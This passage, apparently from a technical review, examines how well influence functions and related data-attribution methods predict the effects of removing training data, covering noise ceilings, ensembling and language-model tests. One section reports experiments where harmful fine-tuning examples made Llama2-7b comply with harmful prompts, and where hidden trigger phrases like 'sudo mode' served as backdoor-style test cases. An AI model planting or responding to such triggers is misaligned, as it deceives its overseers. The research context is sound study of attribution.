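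The calculation assumes that the noise is equally large for every removal and independent between retrainings. For the last two rows, it also assumes that the effects within a group are independent and additive, which is not true of near-duplicates. The ceiling applies to the expected correlation over many removals, so a test with 40 examples can exceed it by chance. It is also a limit on Pearson correlation, not Spearman. The Spearman ceiling is almost the same for normally distributed effects (0.19 instead of 0.20), but if a few examples have very large effects, the Pearson ceiling can be high even though noise scrambles the order of all the others.

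Noise in the original model's loss doesn't affect the ranking as long as researchers subtract the same original loss from every result, because it shifts all the measured effects equally.

For single images in a large dataset, the ceiling may be far lower than 0.20. If effects are additive, the variance of the summed effects over random halves of n examples is about n/4 times the variance of single effects. In Vary and colleagues' ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, noise produced 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of subset. If that ratio held for random halves of 50,000 images, the ratio for single images would be about 43,000, and the ceiling with one retraining would be 0.005. The top-ranked images have much larger effects than typical ones, so tests restricted to them should have a higher ceiling.

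The ceiling is the square root of the correlation between two independent sets of retrainings, so researchers can estimate it without knowing the true effects. K and Søgaard found a correlation of 0.13 between two averages of 20 leave-one-out retrainings on MNIST, which implies a ceiling of about 0.36 for such an average and 0.09 for a single run.

### Correcting for the noise

As an alternative to averaging out the noise, Vary and colleagues train at least two models on each subset and estimate the noise variance from the differences between them. They subtract this estimate from the variance of the measured outputs, then recompute the correlation with the smaller variance.

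On CIFAR-10, this correction with two runs per subset left much less bias than plain averaging over 20 runs. According to the error bounds, halving the error takes about eight times as many runs with plain averaging, but only four times as many with the correction.

The method works for the LDS because removing a large share of the data has a sizeable effect, but it would not work for a typical leave-one-out test. With the illustrative values, 40 removals and two retrainings each, the estimate of the true effects' variance would have a standard error about four times as large as the variance itself, so the corrected correlation would be meaningless.

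### Noise in small image classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether removing a single training example had a detectable average effect. They treated a trained model as a random draw from the models that a dataset could produce. For each removal, they trained ten two-layer convolutional networks with the example and ten without it, and kept the last five checkpoints of each.

With 150 MNIST images, the average p-value was much lower when only the batches varied than when the initial parameters varied, so the paper concludes that initialisation is the larger source of noise. The difference is less certain on CIFAR-10, because the paper gives both 0.49 and 0.62 for varying batches, compared with 0.69 for varying initialisation.

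The noise was also a bigger problem on the full MNIST training set of 60,000 images, where the average p-value was 0.76 in a sample of 1,000 pairs of training and test examples. This would be expected if each example's effect shrinks as the dataset grows.

Nguyen and colleagues also concluded that more complex models give less reliable effects. A pretrained vision transformer, fine-tuned on the 150 MNIST images with small adapter layers, had an average p-value of 0.79 even though only the batches varied. The evidence from adding a third convolutional layer is weaker. The main text compares an average of 0.025 for two layers with 0.37 for three, but an appendix lists the three-layer result under varying initialisation, where the two-layer network averaged 0.33. If the appendix is right, the extra layer made little difference.

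These p-values are more useful for comparing settings than as probabilities. If removals had no effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, so averages of 0.69 to 0.79 suggest that the test overstates the noise in some settings. In other settings it may understate the noise, because it treats all 2,500 pairings of the 50 models on each side as independent.

In every experiment with convolutional networks, some pairs of examples had effects clearly larger than the noise. Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating attribution methods on such pairs, and not using the methods where no such pairs exist.

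### Predicting a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues make the randomness part of what attribution should predict. A dataset determines a probability distribution over trained models, and therefore over any measurement on them, such as the loss on one test example. They define the distributional influence of a training example as the difference between the distributions of that measurement with and without the example. The difference can take several forms:

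- Mean influence is the difference between the two averages.
- Variance influence is the change in how much the measurement varies between runs.
- Wasserstein influence is the distance one must move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other, so it reflects changes in both the average and the shape.

These definitions can rank different examples highest. In a regression task with one input, removing one example changed the average prediction the most. Removing a neighbouring example shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs, and the neighbouring example had the largest Wasserstein influence.

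Mlodozeniec and colleagues then ranked 20 random subsets of the training data, each with 10% of the examples missing. They compared rankings by a distance that ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 200, and averages about 133 for unrelated ones. For a network trained to predict the strength of concrete, the mean and Wasserstein rankings were 27 apart, but the mean and variance rankings were 130 apart, or essentially unrelated. Some of that disagreement may be noise, because they trained 50 models per subset, and a variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20%.

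When researchers average over retraining runs, the ordinary linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests only how well a method predicts changes in the mean output. Mlodozeniec and colleagues extended the score to changes in variance across runs, and only unrolled differentiation predicted those changes well.

### A derivation without convexity

The standard derivation of influence functions needs a single best model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead start from unrolled differentiation. The derivative for removing training data, r, has the opposite sign to J, the derivative for giving that data slightly more weight.

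Suppose training settles at a local minimum, where the training loss has Hessian H and the removed example has gradient g. As in the one-parameter model, r can then settle only at a value that further training leaves unchanged, which requires Hr = g. If H is invertible, the solution is H⁻¹g, the influence function.

Different runs can converge to different minima, and in each run the derivative approaches the influence function computed at that run's minimum. One can therefore train many models, shift each by its own influence-function prediction, and treat the shifted models as approximate samples from the distribution of models trained without the example.

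The proof replaces convexity with other assumptions. The step sizes must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough for training to converge, and the run must end at a local minimum. The Hessian may have zero eigenvalues there, but the removed example's gradient must have no component in the corresponding flat directions, and the other eigenvalues must not be arbitrarily small. If there are zero eigenvalues, the theorem determines r only in the curved directions, and its components in the flat directions depend on the history of the run.

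A second derivation treats the final parameters as a draw from a Boltzmann distribution, in which parameters with higher loss are exponentially less likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the global minima, which may form a connected set. Reweighting one example moves this set slightly. Among smooth ways of shifting the parameters, the influence function gives the best match to the new distribution for small changes in weight. The proof requires the example's loss to be the same at all the minima. Otherwise, removing the example could make some minima more likely than others, and the influence function would not capture that change.

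Both results concern very small changes in weight, so they do not guarantee a good prediction for a complete removal. In the earlier two-parameter model, the derivative is correct for any small change in B's weight, and the influence function predicts that every run still ends at (2, 0) after B is removed. Each run actually ends at the point on the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 nearest to where it started. If the two initial parameters are independent standard normal draws, θ₁ then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, instead of the predicted 2 and 0.

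In an experiment on the concrete data, the changes predicted by unrolled differentiation and by influence functions became more similar as training continued, reaching a correlation of about 0.9. They agreed more closely with smaller step sizes. The flat directions contributed almost nothing to the predicted changes, so leaving them out made little difference in this case.

### Leave-one-out with hundreds of runs

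Mlodozeniec and colleagues say of poor retraining results, "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy." They tested this on the concrete dataset with a network of three hidden layers of 128 units each. They removed single training examples, retrained with new random seeds, and compared the outputs for one test example with the predictions.

With individual runs, the correlation was close to zero. Averaging over more seeds, up to several hundred, brought it close to 0.9. If the noise were eight times as large as the true effects, the ceiling formula would give a similar pattern, with 0.12 for one run and 0.90 for about 270.

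This is good evidence that single removals have consistent effects that a first-order method can predict, even when those effects are undetectable in individual runs. But the predictions came from unrolled differentiation, not influence functions. The two methods agreed well after long training on the same data. If both correlations of 0.9 held for the same networks and removals, the correlation between influence functions and retraining would be at least 0.62. This bound is only an inference, and it applies to a small regression network.

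### Averaging scores over several trained models

Influence scores are noisy too, because they depend on the gradients and curvature of one particular trained model. Researchers often reduce this noise by ensembling, which means averaging the scores from several models trained with different seeds. If c is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance in the scores from one model, the correlation after averaging over E models is the noise-free correlation times 1/√(1 + c/E).

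This reduction comes on top of the one from noisy retraining. If the scores from one model were as noisy as a single retraining in the illustrative example, the expected correlation would be only 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, even if the average of the scores over all models were perfect. Retraining 107 times per example would raise it only to 0.18, because the scores would still be noisy.

Vary and colleagues used this relationship to predict how much a larger ensemble would help. In most cases, scores from two models were enough to predict the LDS of larger ensembles to within 0.008 on CIFAR-10 and two language tasks. One version of TRAK had noisier scores and needed five models on CIFAR-10.

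Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found that averaging often raised the LDS of their more accurate influence functions from about 0.5 to 0.6. If their ensembles removed nearly all the score noise, c was about 0.44 and a larger ensemble would barely raise the LDS further. Averaging cannot remove errors that all the models share, such as those caused by an unsuitable Hessian approximation.

Score noise also affects the search for mislabelled data. Nguyen and colleagues gave 10% of their training images wrong labels and ranked the images by self-influence. The share of wrong labels near the top of the ranking varied widely between trained models, so a result from a single model may be partly due to chance.

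### One run or the average run

Averaging over retraining runs is appropriate for predicting the average effect of removing training examples. Bae, Lin and colleagues call the single-example version of this expected leave-one-out retraining. Someone choosing data for a future model needs this average, because the seed's effect on that model is still unknown.

Someone investigating an error in an existing model may instead want to know how that training run would have turned out without a given training example. MAGIC predicts this single-run target by keeping every random choice fixed.

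The average effect of removing an example across seeds can be very different from its effect for a single seed. Suppose that removing the example raises the test loss by 0.1 for half of all seeds and lowers it by 0.1 for the rest. The average effect is zero, so a score that correctly predicts the average would miss the large, repeatable effect for any one seed.

Fixing the seed therefore doesn't necessarily raise the highest achievable correlation for scores that predict the average effect across seeds. The part of an effect that is specific to one seed is no longer measurement noise, but these scores still can't predict it, so it lowers the correlation as much as random noise of the same size.

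*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) uses a target between these two. It continues training one trained model with a smaller learning rate, subtracting 1/n of the chosen example's loss from the loss on every batch. This roughly cancels the example's weight over a full pass through the data. The experiment repeats the extra training from the same model with 100 different data orders, so only the randomness in the extra training varies. One version also subtracts the result of further training on the full dataset, which removes the effect of training for longer.

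### How much of the mismatch noise explains

When researchers remove one ordinary example and retrain once with a new seed, noise alone can produce a correlation near zero, so such a result is almost no evidence about the quality of the influence scores.

Bae, Ng and colleagues also found an average correlation of −0.02 in cold-start tests, even though they reused the original run's initial parameters and batch order. Reusing them cancels noise only if the runs stay close together. With the illustrative values, the ceiling would rise from 0.20 to 0.89 if the losses from two same-seed runs with different removals had a correlation of 0.99, but only to 0.53 if that correlation were 0.9, and to 0.27 if it were 0.5. The large warm-start gaps in these networks suggest that runs may have drifted well apart, so seed-specific effects could still explain much of the poor agreement.

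Noise is a much weaker explanation for low LDS values when they are based on many retrainings. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.25 for EKFAC with 50 models per subset. They reached 0.6 with more accurate inversion and averaged scores, but that is still well below the ceiling.

Nguyen and colleagues' results also point to a cause other than noise. Even after averaging, none of the tested methods' scores correlated with the retraining effects. When the initial parameters varied, noise could explain this, because each average used only ten independent runs and Mlodozeniec and colleagues needed hundreds. Noise is a less likely explanation in the MNIST experiment with fixed initial parameters, where most effects stood out clearly, yet Nguyen and colleagues report the same overall pattern there.

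Nguyen and colleagues also repeated the comparison using only pairs whose retraining effects had p-values below 0.05. The correlations rose on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 but stayed weak. Influence functions agreed considerably better with the effect of taking one extra training step on an example. They attribute the remaining mismatch to a difference in scope, since influence scores describe a small change around the trained model, while retraining can change the whole run.

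## What retraining shows in language models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues needed hundreds of runs to measure the effect of removing single training examples in a small regression network, and language models take far longer to train. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained small language models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. Each run took a median of 23 hours on an H100, a graphics processor for AI work. Retraining once without each sentence would take one H100 about 6,400 years, and a single run per sentence would measure mostly noise. Other research uses much larger models, and the largest in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), which introduced the attribution method TrackStar, had 8 billion parameters and a training set of 365 million passages.

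Researchers therefore use substitutes, and only some of these compare a ranking with retraining:

| Test | What it shows about an influence ranking |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune a pretrained model without chosen examples | Whether the scores predict retraining effects, but only for the fine-tuning data |
| Remove the top-ranked documents and retrain | Whether the top group matters, not whether its order is right |
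| Remove a whole category of data and retrain | Whether the scores favour data that matters as a group |
| Look for documents that state a fact | Whether the scores find those documents, with no retraining |

Tests that repeat pretraining also use small models.

### Leave-one-out tests in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning runs are short enough to repeat thousands of times. Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, 8,000 times, each time on a random half of 4,656 text passages. MAGIC's nearly perfect predictions for a language model were also for fine-tuning runs.

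*LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scaling up data attribution, includes a leave-one-out test with GPT-2 and only 1,024 training sequences. The test removed 50 randomly chosen sequences one at a time and used 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs. Scores from LoGRA, an influence method that works with compressed gradients, had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.36 with the retraining effects over 487 test passages. Both the scores and the effects were averaged over the 50 seeds. The scores therefore partly predict the effect of removing a single sequence, though each sequence was about a thousandth of the data, a far larger share than any document has in pretraining.

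### Influence scores at 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models previously studied this way were vision transformers with 300 million. They used EKFAC and found its scores competitive with those from iterative solvers that need much more computation. Like their comparison with the PBRF, this test checks the calculation but doesn't show whether removing the top-ranked passages and retraining would change the model as predicted.

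The patterns they found in the scores have the same limitation, since they don't establish what the models depend on. Sindlinger and colleagues summarise their patterns as showing that surface features drive influence more than meaning does, while Dai and colleagues note that the influential text for larger models shares fewer words with the test text.

### Li and colleagues' tests on fine-tuned models

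Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, which have about 7 billion parameters each, using LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of added parameters. They ranked the fine-tuning examples with two influence methods, DataInf and LiSSA, and with the plain product of gradients. Their baseline was RepSim, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts.

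In each task, they decided beforehand which training examples ought to be influential:

- For a harmful response, these were the harmful examples in a mixed training set.
- For a test example from a known class, they were the training examples in the same class. The classes were emotions, grammatical transformations or types of arithmetic problem.
- For a response to a hidden trigger phrase such as "sudo mode", they were the training examples with the same phrase.

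The table shows how often the top-ranked example was one of these. Each range covers both models and, in the middle column, all three gradient-based methods.

| Task | Gradient-based methods | RepSim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 83–95% | 98–100% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–21% | 96–98% |
| Emotions | 27–44% | 89–92% |
| Grammatical transformations | 14–54% | 100% |
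| Arithmetic problems | 94–99% | 100% |
| One trigger phrase | 72–82% | 100% |
| Five trigger phrases | 16–43% | 96–100% |

When harmful examples made up 8% of the data, LiSSA was right only 0.3% of the time for Llama2-7b, compared with 8% for random picks. This suggests that a few benign examples ranked first for nearly every prompt, perhaps because their gradients were large. Dai and colleagues and Sindlinger and colleagues adjust for the size of each training gradient to prevent this.

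The harmful examples mattered as a group. Llama2-7b complied with 0.5% of harmful test prompts after fine-tuning on benign data alone, and with 90% after fine-tuning on a mixture containing 20 harmful examples. For the emotion, grammar and arithmetic classes, Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned new models on the examples that each method ranked highest. The examples selected with RepSim produced better models on emotions and grammar, and all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic. These results show which examples are useful to train on, but they don't measure the effect of removing each one.

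Li and colleagues propose three causes for the failures, one of which is error in the inverse Hessian. They prove that when the Hessian has low rank, its damped inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by the damping term λ, which would reduce the scores to plain gradient products. LiSSA did give almost the same results as those products. But low rank alone is not enough, because the curvature must also be small compared with λ. With the Gauss-Newton matrix, for example, the training gradients lie entirely in the curved directions, however few there are, so large curvature in those directions can still change the scores.

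Another proposed cause is that the model may not have converged during fine-tuning. The accuracy of the gradient-based methods fluctuated between fine-tuning checkpoints, while RepSim's stayed high. This is consistent with incomplete training being a cause, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other possible causes.

Li and colleagues consider the definition of influence the most fundamental problem, because it measures changes in parameters rather than behaviour. Fine-tuning on benign data and on harmful data moved Llama2-7b's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This is weak evidence against influence scores, which depend on the direction of the parameter change as well as its length.

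### Removing a category of data before pretraining

Sindlinger and colleagues (November 2026) tested influence functions on pretraining. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each amount of text, one model trained on everything and another, with the same initial parameters, trained without the sentences that had a chosen property. The grammatical properties were:

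- reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself");
- negative polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore");
- quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars");
- wh-islands, a restriction on questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?").

They also removed the evidence for facts such as Paris being the capital of France by taking out every sentence that mentioned both names. For less common names, they removed sentences that mentioned either one.

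A model passed a grammar test if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. At 5.6 billion training tokens, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy from 75% to 50% for reflexives, from 86% to 54% for negative polarity items and from 59% to 45% for wh-islands. Accuracy on quantifiers after "there" stayed above chance, possibly because the filter missed some examples. The drops were generally smaller with less training text, and at 68 million tokens, removing reflexives raised accuracy by 3.6 points.

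Facts were much harder to remove. The model trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, got 18.8% of the facts with enough support in its data right. Retrained without the supporting sentences, it got 15.1% right. For a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, accuracy fell from 20.5% to 17.3%. Both filtered models still got right more than half of the facts that the full models had learned.

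Sindlinger and colleagues then took the test sentences that only the full model got right. For each, they ranked a sample of about 5 million training sentences by influence on the correct test sentence minus influence on the incorrect one. They compared three ways of computing influence: K-FAC, TrackStar (which estimates curvature from the gradients themselves) and GradSim (which ignores curvature). Their text-matching baseline was BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query.

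The table shows how many of the ten top-ranked sentences had the removed property, for the two models with the most training text.

| Property | Best influence method | Share of the top ten | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | K-FAC | 86% | Lower |
| Negative polarity items | K-FAC | At most 51% | Lower |
| Wh-islands | K-FAC | At most 51% | About the same |
| Reflexives | K-FAC | 30% | 100% |
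| Facts, Common Corpus | TrackStar | At most 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | TrackStar | At most 26% | Lower |

GradSim was consistently the weakest, so accounting for curvature helped. More training text made only a modest difference, except for reflexives, where the share was significantly higher in models trained on less text. BM25 did poorly on facts partly because Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the sentences by the difference between their scores for the correct and incorrect test sentences. Those test sentences differ only in the answer, so subtracting cancels the matches for every other word. BM25 did much better when they ranked by the correct sentence alone.

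### Why a relevant sentence may lack the property

Many of the top-ranked sentences without the removed property were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "the boy" goes with masculine pronouns. A sentence with a negative but no polarity item could likewise help a model learn to use "anymore".

For facts in the Wikipedia model, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both names, while 66% mentioned just one. Sentences with one name may teach the model which answers are common. Some of the others stated the relation with a different answer, such as "capital of" with Germany. But 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to their adjustment for gradient size, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

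Finding the removed category is also easier than predicting what each sentence contributes. Removing all the reflexives shows that they matter together, but some of those sentences may be redundant while others have a large effect. BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives by matching words such as "himself", without using the trained model.

A technical check by Sindlinger and colleagues shows that the order of the ranking has little effect on this test. Two ways of applying K-FAC-type curvature ranked the relevant sentences quite differently, with Spearman correlations as low as 0.20, yet the share of the top ten with the target property differed by at most six points. At most one of two rankings with a correlation of 0.20 can closely match the retraining effects, but this test would rate them about equally.

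Sindlinger and colleagues also used only one random seed and ordered the training data independently for the full and filtered models. Chance may therefore explain why only the full model got some of the test sentences right.

### Removing the top-ranked sentences

Dai and colleagues tested whether top-ranked training sentences matter even when they aren't direct examples of the grammatical phenomenon being studied. They used EKFAC to rank sentences by their influence on 15 such phenomena. For each one, they set aside the direct examples, removed the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the data), and retrained from scratch with the same initial parameters and data order. For comparison, they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

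For all 15 phenomena and all five initialisations, removing the top-ranked sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the top-ranked sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest. Removing the sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3.

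For the five phenomena with at least 60,000 direct examples, removing that many direct examples generally hurt the model less than removing the same number of top-ranked indirect ones. The sentences that count as misses in a test like Sindlinger and colleagues' may therefore include some that strongly affect the model.

This is strong evidence that the top of an influence ranking is better than chance in pretraining, but it concerns one group of 60,000 sentences. As Dai and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the scores predict the size of retraining effects. The drops were also larger for phenomena the original models had learned poorly. For some of these, removing the sentences may have changed the models' preferences among the test's sentence templates more than their knowledge of grammar.

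### Stating a fact and contributing to it

Fact-retrieval tests assume that the most influential documents are those that state the fact. By this standard, influence methods often do worse than simple text search methods such as BM25. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, TrackStar found fewer fact-stating documents than BM25. They also cite *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis and colleagues, 2025), where documents supporting a fact were among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. However, *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that attribution methods outperformed BM25 when consistent errors in the training labels made matching words a less reliable guide.

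In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts and varied the number of documents that stated each one. As that number rose from 1 to 50, the share of these documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to below 10%. They treat this as a failure of attribution, but a lower score for each document may be correct for predicting single removals, because removing one of 50 documents that state the same fact should change little.

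They also compared retrieval with retraining directly. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts it had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 top-ranked examples, the same as the number of examples stating the 50 facts, and fine-tuned again from the pretrained model. The table shows the average drop in accuracy on the 50 facts, compared with retraining on all the data.

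| Examples removed | Share of fact-stating examples removed | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All that state the facts | 100% | 9 |
| Top-ranked by BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| Top-ranked by Grad-Dot | 8% | 7 |
| Top-ranked by TRAK | 13% | 8 |
| Top-ranked by EKFAC | 17% | 30 |
| Grad-Dot with log-odds | 17% | 22 |
| TRAK with log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EKFAC with log-odds | 27% | 44 |

Removing every example that stated the facts had less than a third of the effect of removing the examples EKFAC selected, most of which did not state them. A method can therefore fail a retrieval test and still find the data that matters most in retraining. Removing the EKFAC and log-odds selections also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind by 8 to 15 points, so some of the removed examples probably taught the model how to answer a type of question.

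The log-odds versions change the loss used for the training gradients. If the model gives the correct next word probability p, the usual loss is −log p, while the negative log-odds is −log[p/(1 − p)]. The usual gradient is 1 − p times the log-odds gradient, so it almost vanishes for a word the model already predicts confidently. Zhang and Zhang described the same problem in wide networks. The log-odds gradient doesn't have the factor 1 − p, so confidently predicted words keep their weight.

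Text matching can also find data that affects what a model learns. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that removing documents relevant to a fact suppressed learning of it, and that the effect seemed larger when the documents were chosen with BM25 than with DPR, a neural search method. Adding top-ranked data is less reliable than removing it. In Heo and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1-8B, adding random examples worked better than adding top-ranked ones.

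### From small models to large ones

Small-model tests are more useful if data affects larger models in the same way. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compares a model of 57 million parameters with one of 760 million, which took 175 times as much compute to train. Across different choices of training data, the two models' test losses were highly correlated. The strength of the correlation depended on the test data and on the size of the small model.

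Those comparisons changed the whole mix of training data, so they don't show that single documents have the same effects at both sizes. They also compare one model with another, not influence scores with retraining. If scores correlate at 0.36 with the effects of removals in a small model, as LoGRA's did in GPT-2, and those effects correlate at 0.9 with the effects in a large model, the correlation between the scores and the large model's effects could be anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.73.
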